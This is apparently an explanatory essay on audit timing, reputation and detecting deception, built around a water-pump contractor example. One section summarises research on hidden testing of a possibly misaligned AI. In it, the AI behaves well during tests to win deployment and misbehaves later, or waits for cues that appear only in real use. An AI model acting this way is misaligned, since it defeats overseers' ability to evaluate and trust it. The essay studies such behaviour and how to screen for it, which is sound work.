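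He can do this because even the most scrupulous type sometimes lies, so an exposed lie damages an adviser's reputation without destroying it, and he can rebuild it by telling the truth for a while. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, while clients are still learning about the adviser, the less scrupulous types are certain to lie only when clients are almost sure he is the most scrupulous type. A near-perfect reputation is therefore a warning sign. But this is the best equilibrium for the adviser, and clients may do better in others.

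*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) models a patient seller who, whatever her type, gains from betraying buyers by an amount only she knows. In every equilibrium that is best for her, her behaviour changes over time. Such a seller would therefore not choose the constant cheating rate that made the arithmetic of clean records simple.

The agent may also be able to tamper with the record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), an opportunistic seller can behave badly and then erase the evidence at a low cost, so buyers see only clean records. A patient seller still builds a reputation for good behaviour, because buyers judge honesty by the length of the record, and a seller who erases entries has a shorter one. If the pump contractor supplies his own references, the funder should expect all of them to be good and give more weight to how many there are.

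## Announced, random and hidden audits

A contractor who chooses when to cheat needs some idea of when the engineer will come, so the funder has to decide how much to reveal. It can announce the dates, draw them at random, or disguise its checks as ordinary work. Announcing the dates lets a cheat prepare, but in some models it is still the best choice, either because the principal learns more from announced audits or because the agent wouldn't believe a promise of random ones.

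### Random visits and effort

Varas and colleagues model a firm whose quality changes over time and whose income depends on what the public believes about that quality. The principal commits to a schedule of inspections and publishes the results. It can't fine the firm, so a bad result hurts the firm only by damaging its reputation.

Suppose the pump contractor also runs a water-treatment plant. He earns $100,000 a year more if his other customers are sure the plant is in good order than if they are sure it isn't. Taking proper care of it costs him $40,000 a year. About once a year, at an unpredictable moment, something happens at the plant, such as a flood or a part wearing out. If he is taking care at the time, the plant has an 80% chance of being in good order afterwards; otherwise it will be in poor order. He discounts the future at 10% a year.

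Care benefits him only if an inspection reveals its results. Allowing for customers giving a result less weight as it ages, a good result is worth about $91,000 more to him than a bad one. If an inspection were always imminent, care would earn him 80% of $91,000, or $73,000, about once a year, for a cost of $40,000. But an inspection *t* years away is worth only *e*⁻¹·¹ᵗ times as much, partly because he discounts the future, but mostly because another change at the plant may wipe out the effect of today's care before the inspection. He takes care only if this factor averages at least 40/73, or 0.55.

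When visit dates are announced, the contractor is most tempted to neglect the plant just after a visit. The funder has to visit every 6.5 months to keep the factor at 0.55 even then. The factor climbs towards 1 as the next date approaches, which gives the contractor much more incentive than it needs. Random visits at a constant rate keep the factor at 0.55 all the time, and one visit every 8.9 months on average is enough. Over ten years, that is about 13 visits instead of 18.

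If *r* is the discount rate, λ is the rate at which conditions change and *w* is the factor the agent requires, the longest gap between announced inspections is ln(1/*w*)/(*r* + λ). The lowest constant rate for random inspections is (*r* + λ)*w*/(1 − *w*). Varas and colleagues prove that no cheaper schedule keeps the agent working if the principal puts no value on the information itself. If a schedule ever gives the agent more incentive than necessary, the principal can save money by postponing some inspections.

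### Fixed dates and information

Some principals do value the information. Varas and colleagues give the example of a school regulator. Families choose between a school they know is mediocre and another whose quality varies, and they choose better if they know how good the second school currently is.

Random visits are a poor way to collect such information. If the engineer finds the treatment plant in good order, and the contractor keeps taking care, there is a 98% chance that it will still be in good order a month later, so the funder would learn almost nothing from another visit then. After a year the chance is 87%, so a visit is more useful. But when random visits average 8.9 months apart, about 11% come within a month of the previous one, and about 13% come more than 18 months after it.

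A principal that cares only about information should audit once it is uncertain enough to justify the cost. Its uncertainty grows at a predictable pace after each result, so the best date for the next audit is predictable.

### A quiet period followed by surprise

When the principal values both effort and information, the best policy often mixes predictable and random timing. After each inspection, the principal makes no visits for a fixed period. When that period ends, the principal inspects immediately with some probability, and otherwise inspects at random times at a constant rate. The gap avoids inspections that would reveal little, and the prospect of a visit when it ends keeps the agent working in the meantime.

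Varas and colleagues solve an example with the same discount rate, cost of effort and rate of change as the treatment plant, though quality in their example varies continuously. The quiet period lasts just under two months. When it ends, their formula gives a 24% chance of an immediate visit, followed by random visits at the same rate as before. Inspections come every 8.7 months on average instead of every 8.9, so avoiding the least informative visits adds very little to the cost.

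A principal with many agents can run this policy with two lists. Agents it has recently inspected go on the first list and are exempt from inspection while they are there. When an agent's time on that list runs out, the principal either inspects the agent immediately or moves it to the second list, from which the principal picks agents to inspect at random.

When inspections are cheap, fixed dates work better, because a principal that values information will inspect so often for its own purposes that the agent takes care anyway. Random visits are better if inspections are expensive, if effort is a heavy burden on the agent, or if conditions change very quickly, since rapid change makes window dressing before an announced date easier.

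The quiet period can also depend on the last result. From 2009, British inspectors visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. In the model, this schedule makes sense if information about bad schools is especially valuable. Varas and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation that their model leaves out, which is that inspections burden schools, so having fewer of them is a reward.

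Their model also has no fines and assumes the principal always wants full effort. They expect that limited fines would shift the best policy towards fixed dates, because fines would provide some of the agent's motivation.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The case for random visits depends on the contractor discounting the future more heavily than the funder does. Postponing a visit by a year cuts the contractor's incentive to take care by two thirds, but it cuts the funder's cost, discounted at 10%, by only about a tenth. An early visit therefore provides more incentive for its cost than a later one, and a random schedule always leaves some chance that a visit will come soon. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates would be best for a sufficiently impatient principal, even one that cared only about effort.

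The best timing of inspections can also depend on the agent's task. The published version of *Relational enforcement* (Achim, formerly Wagner, and Knoepfle, 2024) cites a model in which the principal commits to an inspection policy in advance. Inspections in this model should come at fixed dates if the agent's job is to achieve a breakthrough, but at random if it is to avoid a breakdown. An inspection can reveal past shirking as well as the current state, and an agent that fails one loses the contract.

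Suppose a contractor earns a monthly fee for drilling until he strikes water. If he works, this takes 12 months on average, with the same chance of success each month. If he idles, he never strikes water, and the fee continues until somebody checks his drilling log. If we ignore discounting, one visit every 12 months is just enough to make him work, since he can expect 12 months' fees whether he works or idles. Random visits averaging one a year are also enough.

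But the fixed schedule needs fewer visits. About 63% of honest contractors strike water before the first visit is due, so an honest contractor receives 0.58 visits on average, compared with one under the random schedule. An idle contractor never finishes early, so a late, fixed visit still catches him while saving money on honest contractors.

Now suppose another contractor maintains the pumps at a dam. If he does the maintenance, he makes $1,000 a month, and the contract lasts two years on average before ending for some unrelated reason. If he skips the maintenance, he makes $3,000 a month, but the monthly chance that the contract ends doubles, because neglected pumps can fail and the funder dismisses him if they do.

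Here the funder needs a fixed visit every 13 months to keep the contractor honest, or about 1.4 visits over the life of an honest contract. Random visits averaging one every two years also keep him honest, and an honest contract then needs only one on average. A distant visit does little to deter a contractor from neglecting the pumps, because they may well fail before it happens. But if he is honest, the pumps keep running and the funder has to pay for the visit.

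These results depend on neglect leaving lasting evidence. In the model by Varas and colleagues, an inspection shows only the plant's condition on the day, so a firm that has been slacking may still recover before the inspection. Here, one idle month permanently spoils the driller's log, so advance notice of an audit doesn't help him prepare.

### When nobody can enforce the schedule

So far we have assumed that the principal keeps to its audit schedule even when it would rather save the money. Achim and Knoepfle drop this assumption. In their model, the agent knows whether he is complying with the rules and reports on this to the principal, who can inspect him and impose fines up to some limit. The agent's effort improves his chance of complying but can't guarantee it.

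In the best equilibrium where the agent always works and tells the truth, the principal inspects on a fixed cycle. Each inspection confirms what the agent has already said, so the principal learns nothing about compliance. The principal still inspects to show the agent that someone is watching. If an inspection doesn't happen on the due date, the agent notices at once, concludes that nobody is checking, and stops making an effort.

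Random visits lack this safeguard, because the agent can't tell whether the principal skipped a visit or none was drawn. A principal without commitment will choose at random between several dates only if it expects the same total cost from each. It could then always choose the earliest at no extra cost, and Achim and Knoepfle show that it can do so without weakening the agent's incentives. Random timing would save money for a principal that could commit to it, but has no benefit otherwise.

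The fines in this equilibrium follow the same cycle. Suppose the funder can't commit, and the contractor at the treatment plant responds to fines instead of reputation. The cost of care and the rate of change are the same as before, and the contractor can walk away at a loss of $1 million, which limits what the funder can demand. Achim and Knoepfle's formula then gives a visit every 20 months for as long as he reports that the plant is in good order.

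If the contractor reports that the plant has failed, visits stop until it is back in order, and he pays a fine. The fine is about $6,000 one month after a visit, about $85,000 after ten months, and almost $270,000 just before the next visit. He also pays a steady charge while the plant remains out of order. The fine starts low because a contractor whose plant fails soon after a visit has plenty of time to fix it before the next one, so he will keep quiet about the failure unless the fine for admitting it is small. Achim and Knoepfle compare this with an American environmental programme that reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations early.

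The arrangement works only if conditions change slowly. If the plant could fail and recover within a day, a visit every 20 months would reveal little about the contractor's effort in between. As conditions change faster, the cost of inspections without commitment rises without limit, whereas the cost of random inspections with commitment falls.

Fixed schedules in practice could therefore have more than one explanation. Varas and colleagues attribute regular aircraft checks in the United States to the value of learning about safety hazards. In the 2021 version of *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the regulator may also need to show that it is still vigilant. Both explanations predict regular checks, so we can't tell which is right just from the fact that a schedule exists.

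A principal that wants the savings from random visits has to convince the agent that it will carry them out as promised. Achim and Knoepfle suggest that one body could plan the inspections and another carry them out, with records that anyone can verify.

### Agents that can hide the evidence

The inspections in the treatment-plant examples always revealed the plant's true condition. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) models an agent that can pay to make audits less effective, as Volkswagen did when it developed software to evade emissions tests. In the model, a problem arises at a random moment and only the agent sees it. The principal wants to learn about it quickly. It can audit the agent, and it can offer to pay part of the repair bill if the agent reports the problem.

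The principal never asks the agent to contribute more to the repair than evasion would cost, because the agent would then hide the problem instead. If evasion is completely effective, each cycle begins with a period without audits, during which the agent's share of the repair bill rises. Once the share equals the cost of evasion, it stays there, and an audit follows after a random delay. If the audit finds nothing, the cycle starts again. This policy closely resembles the mixed policy of Varas and colleagues, but here the period without audits comes from the agent's rising share of the bill instead of the value of information.

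Wang and colleagues find that audits should follow a fixed schedule only if evasion is expensive and imperfect and the agent can't afford to repair the problem alone. If evasion is imperfect but cheap, the general problem is intractable, so they look for the best policy within a simpler class, and that policy again uses random audits. In their numerical results, the best audit frequency first rises and then falls as evasion becomes less effective.

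### Tests that look like real work

A principal can also hide whether an audit is taking place, as a shop does when it sends an inspector disguised as a customer. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study hidden audits of an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with the principal's. The principal can test the AI before deciding whether to deploy it, but can't punish it or restrict what it does afterwards.

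If the AI can tell a test from real work, passing the test doesn't help the principal judge whether it is aligned. An aligned AI always behaves well, and a misaligned one will behave well during the test because it wants the principal to deploy it. Both pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was when the pump contractor heard about the engineer's visit and fitted the piston that month.

Hidden tests are easier to arrange for software than for people. A contractor remembers his previous jobs, but a principal can run many copies of an AI or reset its memory after each task. Chen and colleagues call this imperfect recall. The AI knows that it will face *N* tests and perhaps one real task, but not which one it is facing now. Since every task looks the same, it has to behave well with the same probability, *p*, in each.

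Suppose the principal deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. A misaligned AI gets nothing if the principal rejects it. If the principal deploys it, it gets *R* for behaving badly in the real task and −1 for behaving well. It passes every test with probability *p*ᴺ, so its expected payoff is

*p*ᴺ[(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*] = *p*ᴺ[*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*]

If it always behaves badly, the principal never deploys it. If it always behaves well, the principal deploys it, but it never gets to do what it wants. The best value of *p* lies in between, where a small change in *p* makes no difference to the payoff:

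*NRp*ᴺ⁻¹ − (*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)*p*ᴺ = 0

Dividing by *p*ᴺ⁻¹ gives

*p* = *NR* / [(*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)]

The table shows what this means if *R* = 1 and the principal initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned.

| Number of hidden tests | Chance that a misaligned AI behaves well in each task | Chance that it passes every test | Probability that an AI that passes every test is misaligned |
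|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Hidden tests screen out misaligned AIs, because an AI that never misbehaved in a test would never misbehave in the real task either. They also make the few that get through less likely to misbehave. After five tests, a misaligned AI that the principal deploys still behaves well 42% of the time, because it can't be sure that the real task isn't another test.

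Adding tests makes each task more likely to be a test, so a misaligned AI behaves well more often. But it also has more chances to give itself away, and Chen and colleagues show that the second effect is always larger. *p* stays below *R*/(*R* + 1), which is 50% here, however many tests there are, because above that level deployment would be worse for the AI than rejection.

An AI with more to gain from misbehaving is harder to catch, because it is willing to behave well more often for a chance to misbehave. If *R* is 9, it passes five tests 24% of the time, and it takes 20 tests to bring that down to about 5%.

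### Deploying an AI that is sometimes bad

The principal may want to use a misaligned AI if it behaves well often enough. Suppose good behaviour in the real task is worth 1 to the principal and bad behaviour is worth −1. The principal then benefits on average from deploying the AI if it behaves well more than half the time. If *R* is 9, a misaligned AI would be willing to behave well up to 90% of the time to avoid rejection.

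A principal that can commit should therefore run a very large number of tests and deploy any AI that behaves well in slightly under 90% of them. A misaligned AI would aim just above that pass mark, nearly always succeed, and then behave well in the real task with probability close to 90%. If 20% of AIs are misaligned, the principal's average payoff approaches 0.96, compared with only 0.8 if it could identify and reject every misaligned AI.

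All this assumes that a misaligned AI would rather face rejection than behave well in the real task. Chen and colleagues chose this assumption as the worst case. If the AI would rather behave well, the principal can make it do so all the time, even without commitment or imperfect recall.

### What survives without commitment

With enough hidden tests, the principal can still screen without commitment. The principal has good reason to reject an AI that fails a test, because failing shows that it is misaligned, and good reason to deploy one that passes them all. Neither decision goes against the principal's interests, whereas paying for visits to a contractor who has stopped cheating does.

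The extra gain from discipline disappears. If a misaligned AI behaved well 90% of the time, the principal would want to deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the AI would have no reason to pass them and would stop behaving well. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues construct, a misaligned AI behaves well exactly half the time, so the principal neither gains nor loses by deploying it. The principal's average payoff is 0.8, the same as if it could reject every misaligned AI.

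Imperfect recall is essential here, but a principal could instead leave the AI's memory intact and keep it uncertain by randomizing the number of tests before the real task. If every number from zero to nine is equally likely, the first task has a 10% chance of being real. A misaligned AI does best by misbehaving on that first task, because waiting wouldn't improve its chances and might lead it to behave well in the real task. The principal therefore catches it nine times in ten.

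But to achieve this, the principal has to deploy one AI in ten without testing it. If it considers an untested AI too risky, it will ignore a draw of zero and run a test anyway. The AI can foresee this, so it will behave well in the first task and misbehave in the second. The principal then has no reason to deploy it after one test, because even a misaligned AI would have passed. The same argument applies to each later task in turn. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, a principal facing an AI with a perfect memory can do no better than by deciding on its prior alone. In the example, that would give it 0.6 on average.

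### When the AI recognises some tests

Tests don't have to look exactly like real work. Suppose the real task always looks real, but the AI recognises nine out of ten tests as tests. A misaligned AI will behave well whenever it recognises a test and risk misbehaving otherwise. With *R* = 1, it passes five tests 59% of the time, compared with 1.3% if it couldn't recognise any. With 50 tests, it passes only about 3% of the time.

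Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will screen out nearly every misaligned AI, as long as anything the AI might notice in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. How often the AI recognises a test affects only how many tests the principal needs. But if some clue appears only in real use, the guarantee fails, because the AI can behave well until it sees that clue.

The principal must also be able to judge the results. Chen and colleagues point out that it is easy to check a mathematical proof, but much harder to evaluate a long project that takes planning and many steps. Long projects are also harder to simulate convincingly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most economically valuable tasks may be among the hardest to test this way.

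## What the agent infers when no audit comes

The agents in most of the earlier models knew how often to expect an audit, but not when. A real contractor may have to estimate the rate from experience. The contract may say that the engineer visits in 30% of months, but if she hasn't come for most of a year, he will wonder whether the funder still employs an engineer. He may learn a good deal about the funder from a month without an audit, even though the funder learns nothing about him.

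### Two kinds of inspector

The September 2026 version of *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* by Lukyanov is about this doubt. The 2025 version has a different model. The inspector is one of two types. A constrained inspector rarely manages to audit, perhaps because she can't get access to records. A functioning inspector audits more often, and can raise the rate further by trying harder. The firm is either committed to compliance or willing to break the rules when it pays. Both sides see whether an audit takes place and what it finds, and a finding ends the relationship.

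Let *q*_C be the constrained inspector's audit rate and *q*_F the functioning inspector's. A silent month has probability 1 − *q*_C with the first and 1 − *q*_F with the second, whatever the contractor did that month. It therefore multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by

(1 − *q*_C) / (1 − *q*_F)

and leaves the odds that the contractor is deceptive unchanged.

A clean audit changes both beliefs. The engineer's visit multiplies the odds that she is constrained by *q*_C/*q*_F, and her finding nothing multiplies the odds that the contractor is deceptive by 1 − *sd*, as before. The two updates are independent because the contractor's conduct doesn't affect whether she comes, and her type doesn't affect what she notices once she is there.

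Suppose a constrained inspector visits in 5% of months and a functioning one in 30%, and the contractor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that his inspector is constrained. Each month without a visit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36.

| Silent months in a row | Probability that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of a visit next month |
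|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 54% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 5% |

Neither type's capacity has changed. The contractor expects fewer visits only because he now thinks he is probably dealing with the constrained type.

With the $9,000 fine, cheating pays when the chance of a visit is below 12.5%. A contractor who considers only the current month will therefore start cheating after eight months without a visit. A constrained inspector has a 66% chance of making no visits in the first eight months of a contract, but a functioning one has a 6% chance, so a few contractors will start cheating even under a functioning inspector.

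A single visit cuts the odds that the inspector is constrained to a sixth of what they were, which offsets the evidence from almost six months without a visit. If the engineer turned up after ten months without a visit and found nothing, the contractor's estimate of the chance of a visit next month would rise from 9% to 18%, and he would go back to fitting pistons. By this reasoning, an agent should be most careful just after an audit, although people in some laboratory experiments comply less then.

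### The capacity trap

A functioning inspector might respond to the extra cheating by trying harder, but that may not be enough. In what Lukyanov calls a capacity trap, she tries as hard as she can and the firm still breaks the rules. The firm can see only whether an audit happens, not how hard she tries, and after a long time without one it thinks she probably couldn't audit much more often even if she wanted to.

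Lukyanov gives a two-round example. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, while a functioning one audits 10% of the time with low effort and 98% with high effort. The firm starts out 72% sure that its inspector is constrained, and there is a 5% chance that the firm is the type that never violates. In the second round, the firm gains by violating if the chance of an audit is below 20.4%.

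If the first round brings a clean audit, the firm lowers its estimate of the probability that the inspector is constrained to 7%, and the chance of a violation in the second round is 15%. If the first round brings no audit, the firm raises that estimate to 89%. Even if a functioning inspector then audits 98% of the time, the firm expects an audit with a probability of only 13%, so it violates unless it is the committed type. The chance of an undetected violation in the second round is 12% after a clean audit and 83% after no audit.

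The functioning inspector keeps trying because silence, unlike a clean audit, has given her no reason to trust the firm.

In a longer relationship, a patient firm might keep complying even when audits are rarer than the deterrence threshold requires, because it would lose all its later gains if caught. Lukyanov proves that in every equilibrium, a long enough silence leads even a patient firm to stop complying, as long as the inspector is suspicious enough of the firm to begin with, but that silence may have to be very long. In an example that starts with even odds that the inspector is constrained, seven silent rounds are enough if the firm and a functioning inspector value a payoff next round half as much as the same payoff now. If they value it 90% as much, the proof requires 575 silent rounds, or 48 years of monthly rounds. If they value it 99% as much, it requires 9,892, or 824 years.

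Silences of these lengths guarantee the trap, but it could begin much sooner, or might never begin because an audit could come first. For the 575-round case, Lukyanov proves only that the probability of such a silence is at least 4.5 in a million. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the trap is possible than that it is common.

Enough clean audits in a row end the conditions that guarantee the trap. If they end only because the firm has regained confidence in the inspector, another long period without audits can restore them. But evidence of the firm's honesty never weakens in this model, so after enough clean audits the inspector may no longer think it worth trying hard, and the guarantee then cannot return.

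### Helping the weakest inspectors

The contractor's estimate fell so far because the two types of inspector visit at such different rates. Suppose the funder helps constrained inspectors to visit in 15% of months instead of 5%, and cuts the functioning inspectors' rate from 30% to 27.5%. The contractor still expects a visit in 25% of months at the start, but after ten months without one, his estimate is 21% instead of 9%. Cheating never becomes worthwhile, however long he goes without a visit, because even a constrained inspector's rate is now above the 12.5% threshold.

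Lukyanov proves a general version of this. If two inspectorates have the same average audit rate when functioning inspectors try their hardest, the one with the smaller gap between its inspectors deters better after any stretch without an audit. Narrowing the gap may cost more, however, because an extra visit by an overstretched inspector may be more expensive than one by a colleague with a car and a full team. A visit also restores less confidence when the two types of inspector are more alike. Here it would roughly halve the odds that the inspector is constrained, instead of dividing them by six.

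### Cheating as a test of the monitor

The firm in Lukyanov's model can see when audits happen, so it learns about its inspector without taking any risk. A company manager often can't tell whether an auditor has looked closely at a particular entry, and the only way to find out may be to falsify one and see whether the auditor catches it.

Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, model a manager who doesn't know whether the monitor is effective. An ineffective monitor never catches fraud, but an effective one can, and the penalty then rises more than proportionally with the size of the fraud. The manager starts with small frauds. Each time one goes undetected, the manager thinks it more likely that the monitor is ineffective and commits a larger one.

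One conclusion is that better detection can increase fraud. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is an even chance that the monitor is effective. The table shows the manager's estimate of the risk of being caught in the next fraud if an effective monitor catches 20% of frauds, and if it catches 50%.

| Frauds so far, all undetected | Perceived risk if an effective monitor catches 20% | Perceived risk if it catches 50% |
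|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.5% |

The stronger monitor deters the first fraud better. But a manager who gets away with several frauds soon concludes that the monitor is ineffective, because an effective one would probably have caught at least one of them. Whether total fraud rises depends on how many managers the higher initial risk deters.

Cheynel and colleagues also find that ignoring frauds below a certain size can prevent large ones, if the punishment rises steeply enough above that size. A manager then learns nothing from getting away with a small fraud, and a large one is too risky to use as a test.

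Cheynel and colleagues studied 1,173 American restatements, in which companies corrected earlier accounts that they had probably falsified on purpose. The largest 20% of misstatements made up 92% of the total amount, as one might expect if some frauds grow for years. But the amounts are cumulative, so a fraud that continued at a steady pace for a long time would also look large. The data also exclude undiscovered frauds. The researchers report further tests that support both the growth of individual frauds and the role of learning, and these tests are better evidence for their explanation than the distribution of sizes alone.

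The pump contractor can use a similar test to learn how good the engineer is at spotting false bills, which Lukyanov assumes he already knows. Suppose half of engineers spot 80% of false bills and half spot only 20%. The contractor sends a false bill, and the engineer visits and finds nothing wrong. He now thinks there is an 80% chance that she is the kind who spots only 20%, and he lowers his estimate of her chance of spotting another false bill from 50% to 32%. This makes him more willing to cheat, but the funder sees only a clean audit and trusts him more.

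### Monitors who lose their skills

The monitor may not know how good she is either. In Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020), in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, a good monitor can turn into a bad one, who never detects anything, unless she spends effort on keeping her skills up to date. Neither she nor the agent knows whether she still has them. Let *b* be the probability that she is good. If the agent deceives all the time and she makes no effort, then until she detects something

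d*b*/d*t* = −η*b*(1 − *b*) − γ*b*

where η is the rate at which a good monitor detects the deception and γ is the rate at which neglected skills disappear. The first term has the same form as the equation for the funder's falling suspicion of a contractor with a clean record, except that now confidence in the monitor is falling. It disappears if the agent is honest, because there is then nothing for a good monitor to detect.

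The monitor in this model could deter the agent permanently, but it isn't worth her while because she earns a reward only when she detects something. While her reputation is high, the agent behaves well, so she has nothing to find and lets her skills slip. Her reputation gradually falls until the agent starts deceiving, which gives her a reason to keep up her skills. If she still detects nothing, she gradually loses confidence in her ability and eventually gives up.

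Marinovic and Szydlowski find that term limits reduce deception. The agent gains from deceiving partly because his successes discourage the monitor, and discouraging her is worth less if someone else will soon replace her. Supervising several agents can also help if the monitor can punish each one individually, because each would rather let the others take the risk of testing her. If she can only punish the whole group, they deceive more, since each bears only part of the penalty.

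Much of this depends on paying monitors for detections. A funder could probably avoid some of the decline by paying the engineer for thorough visits, or by rewarding her for finding worn pistons that the funder plants to test her.

Undetected fraud emboldens the agent in some models, but it can also make him more cautious. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues) describes a regulator who investigates more when there is more fraud and concentrates on the most fraudulent firms. Past fraud makes a firm's accounts less informative, so the regulator gains more by investigating (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022). A manager who foresees this has a reason to hold back as his frauds mount up. But when there is little fraud, the regulator gains little from investigating, so it rarely does, and fraud never disappears.

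In this account the manager worries about an able regulator who hasn't yet had enough reason to investigate, while in the account by Cheynel and colleagues he doubts that the monitor can catch anyone. Both papers report supporting data. Which account applies to an agent probably depends on whether he has seen the auditor catch anyone.

### Publishing visits as well as findings

Authorities often publicise the frauds they expose but not the audits that find nothing. Suppose a new contractor takes over the pumps and knows only that no fraud came to light in the past ten months. If his predecessor cheated in 10% of months, the contractor's probability that the inspector is constrained rises from 20% to only 23%. If he also learns that she made no visits in that time, it rises to 84%. If he learns instead that she made three visits and found no fraud, it falls to about 1%.

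Publishing a log of visits therefore helps deterrence if the inspector has been active and harms it if she hasn't. On average, it leaves Bayesian contractors' estimate of the audit rate unchanged. The overall effect depends on whether the average rate is already high enough to deter. If contractors who know nothing else expect visits in 25% of months, all of them will be honest, and a log can only show some of them that their inspector hardly ever comes. If four in five inspectors are constrained, contractors expect visits in only 10% of months and all of them will cheat. A log would then let the functioning inspectors deter the contractors they supervise.

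A funder can't get the benefits of both publishing and withholding the log by publishing it only in busy years, since contractors would soon guess why it was missing in the others.

Publication also affects the monitor's incentives. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, study a regulator that decides what to reveal about a monitor who cares about her reputation. She tries hardest when her reputation is neither very good nor very bad, so the regulator does best to keep it in that range by using random delays or imprecise information. In their model, disclosures that anyone can verify destroy her reputational incentives. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing everything at once, but a weaker one if the auditor's pay or orders already give her a reason to work.

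Whatever it publishes, the funder should keep a full log for itself. Suppose that 20% of contractors are deceptive and cheat every month, and that 20% of all contractors have a constrained inspector. After ten months, the funder will have caught most of the deceptive contractors whose inspectors are unconstrained. Of the deceptive contractors it hasn't caught, 72% will have a constrained inspector. The funder can use the log to look for them where visits have been rarest. Otherwise it would know only that 4% of its apparently honest contractors are deceptive.

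Lukyanov adds that these pairs of deceptive firms and constrained inspectors don't necessarily make up a larger share of all remaining firms, because honest firms are never caught, so they accumulate too. Here the pairs' share falls from 4% to about 3%.

### When silence means less

A contractor who is certain of the audit rate learns nothing from a month without an audit, because it is due to chance. A public draw that he can check, like the roulette wheel in von Stengel's model, would give him that certainty as long as the funder always sends the engineer when the draw selects an audit. An announcement alone would be less convincing. If it lowered the probability he initially assigns to a constrained inspector from 20% to 5%, he would start cheating after 13 months without an audit instead of eight.

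News of other contractors' audits may matter more to a contractor than his own experience. Suppose ten contractors share an inspector, who decides separately each month whether to visit each of them. If they tell one another about her visits, one month with no visits to anyone is as strong a sign that she is constrained as ten months without a visit are to a contractor on his own. But an unconstrained inspector has less than a 3% chance of such a month. She makes three visits a month on average, and one month with three visits is enough to convince all ten contractors that she is almost certainly not constrained. An unconstrained inspector should therefore want contractors to talk to one another.

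The inference can also reverse. Lukyanov assumes that a functioning inspector audits more often than a constrained one even when she isn't trying. If a capable but idle inspector visited in only 2% of months, and a constrained one doing her best visited in 5%, a lack of visits would suggest that the inspector was capable and idle. The contractor would still expect few visits for the time being, but a capable inspector could visit more often as soon as something made her suspicious, which a constrained one couldn't do.

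## Laboratory experiments on audits and deception

Most of the models so far assume that people reason well about one another. A contractor who stays honest until the solar pump has to predict how the funder will interpret his record, and the funder has to recognize that he might be waiting to deceive. Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people reason this way.

### Honest until it matters

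*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) tested a game much like Sobel's, in which an enemy can pose as a friend. The 417 participants were mostly undergraduates in Paris. In each of 20 periods, a computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it to a sender, who reported it to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1 and earned more the closer it was to the truth. At the end of the period, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied.

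In the experiment, one sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth. The others are people who earn more the further the receiver's estimate is from the truth. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. In effect, the receiver audits every message for free and without error, but only after acting on it.

The receiver's choices show how much he trusts the sender. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that a message is false, he earns the most in that period by choosing a number 0.3 away from it.

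If everybody reasoned perfectly, about 14% of the human senders would tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth period, and the rest would lie sooner. Receivers who had heard no lies would put the chance of a lie at 8% in the fourth period and 35% in the fifth. Because of this caution, senders would gain no more by waiting than by lying early.

Of the human senders, 28% waited until the fifth period to lie. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. After four true messages, receivers chose as if the chance of a lie in the fifth period was 28% or 29%, about the same as in the fourth. The actual chance was slightly over half, because more of the remaining senders were humans about to lie than machines.

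### Mistaking a strategist for a coin

Among receivers who had heard four true messages, 57% never became less trusting from one period to the next, even in the fifth. Another 24% became less trusting only in the fifth.

Ettinger and Jehiel think that the trusting receivers reasoned coarsely. The experimenters made each human sender lie in about half of the 20 periods, and told the receivers so. A receiver might conclude that a human has a 50% chance of lying in every period. For that receiver, the odds that the sender is human would start at 4 to 1 and halve with each true message. After four true messages, the odds would be 1 to 4, or 20%, and the receiver would expect a lie in the fifth period with a probability of 10%.

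The funder made the same kind of calculation, assuming that the contractor cheats at a fixed rate. This is correct if the contractor decides at random each month whether to cheat, but badly wrong if the contractor is waiting to cheat on the solar pump.

A sender facing coarse receivers earns 441 points in the first five periods by waiting to lie, compared with 236 by lying at once. Waiting earns only 161 against a receiver who disregards the message in the fifth period. If three quarters of receivers are coarse and the rest disregard that message, waiting earns 371 on average, close to the 361 that real senders earned.

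The trusting receivers averaged 615 points over the first five periods, and the cautious ones averaged 695. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would have earned 675. The trusting receivers would have done better without any messages, even though they found out about every lie immediately afterwards.

In an earlier version of their paper, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) also asked some receivers how likely it was that the sender was a machine. The cautious receivers became slightly less confident of this in the fifth period, then much more confident after the sender told the truth in that period. They seem to have expected a lie, and weren't just nervous about the higher stakes. The trusting receivers treated a true message in the fifth period as no more informative than one in the fourth.

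### Other versions of the game

The exact share of coarse reasoners is less certain. Ettinger and Jehiel assumed that a quarter of people reason well because this reproduces the 28% of senders who waited. More impressively, the same assumption roughly matches the 24% of receivers who turned cautious. It predicts that about 27% of human senders will wait in every version of the game below, whereas perfect reasoning predicts different shares.

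| Version of the game | Senders who wait, if everyone reasons perfectly | Senders who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 28% |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 25% |
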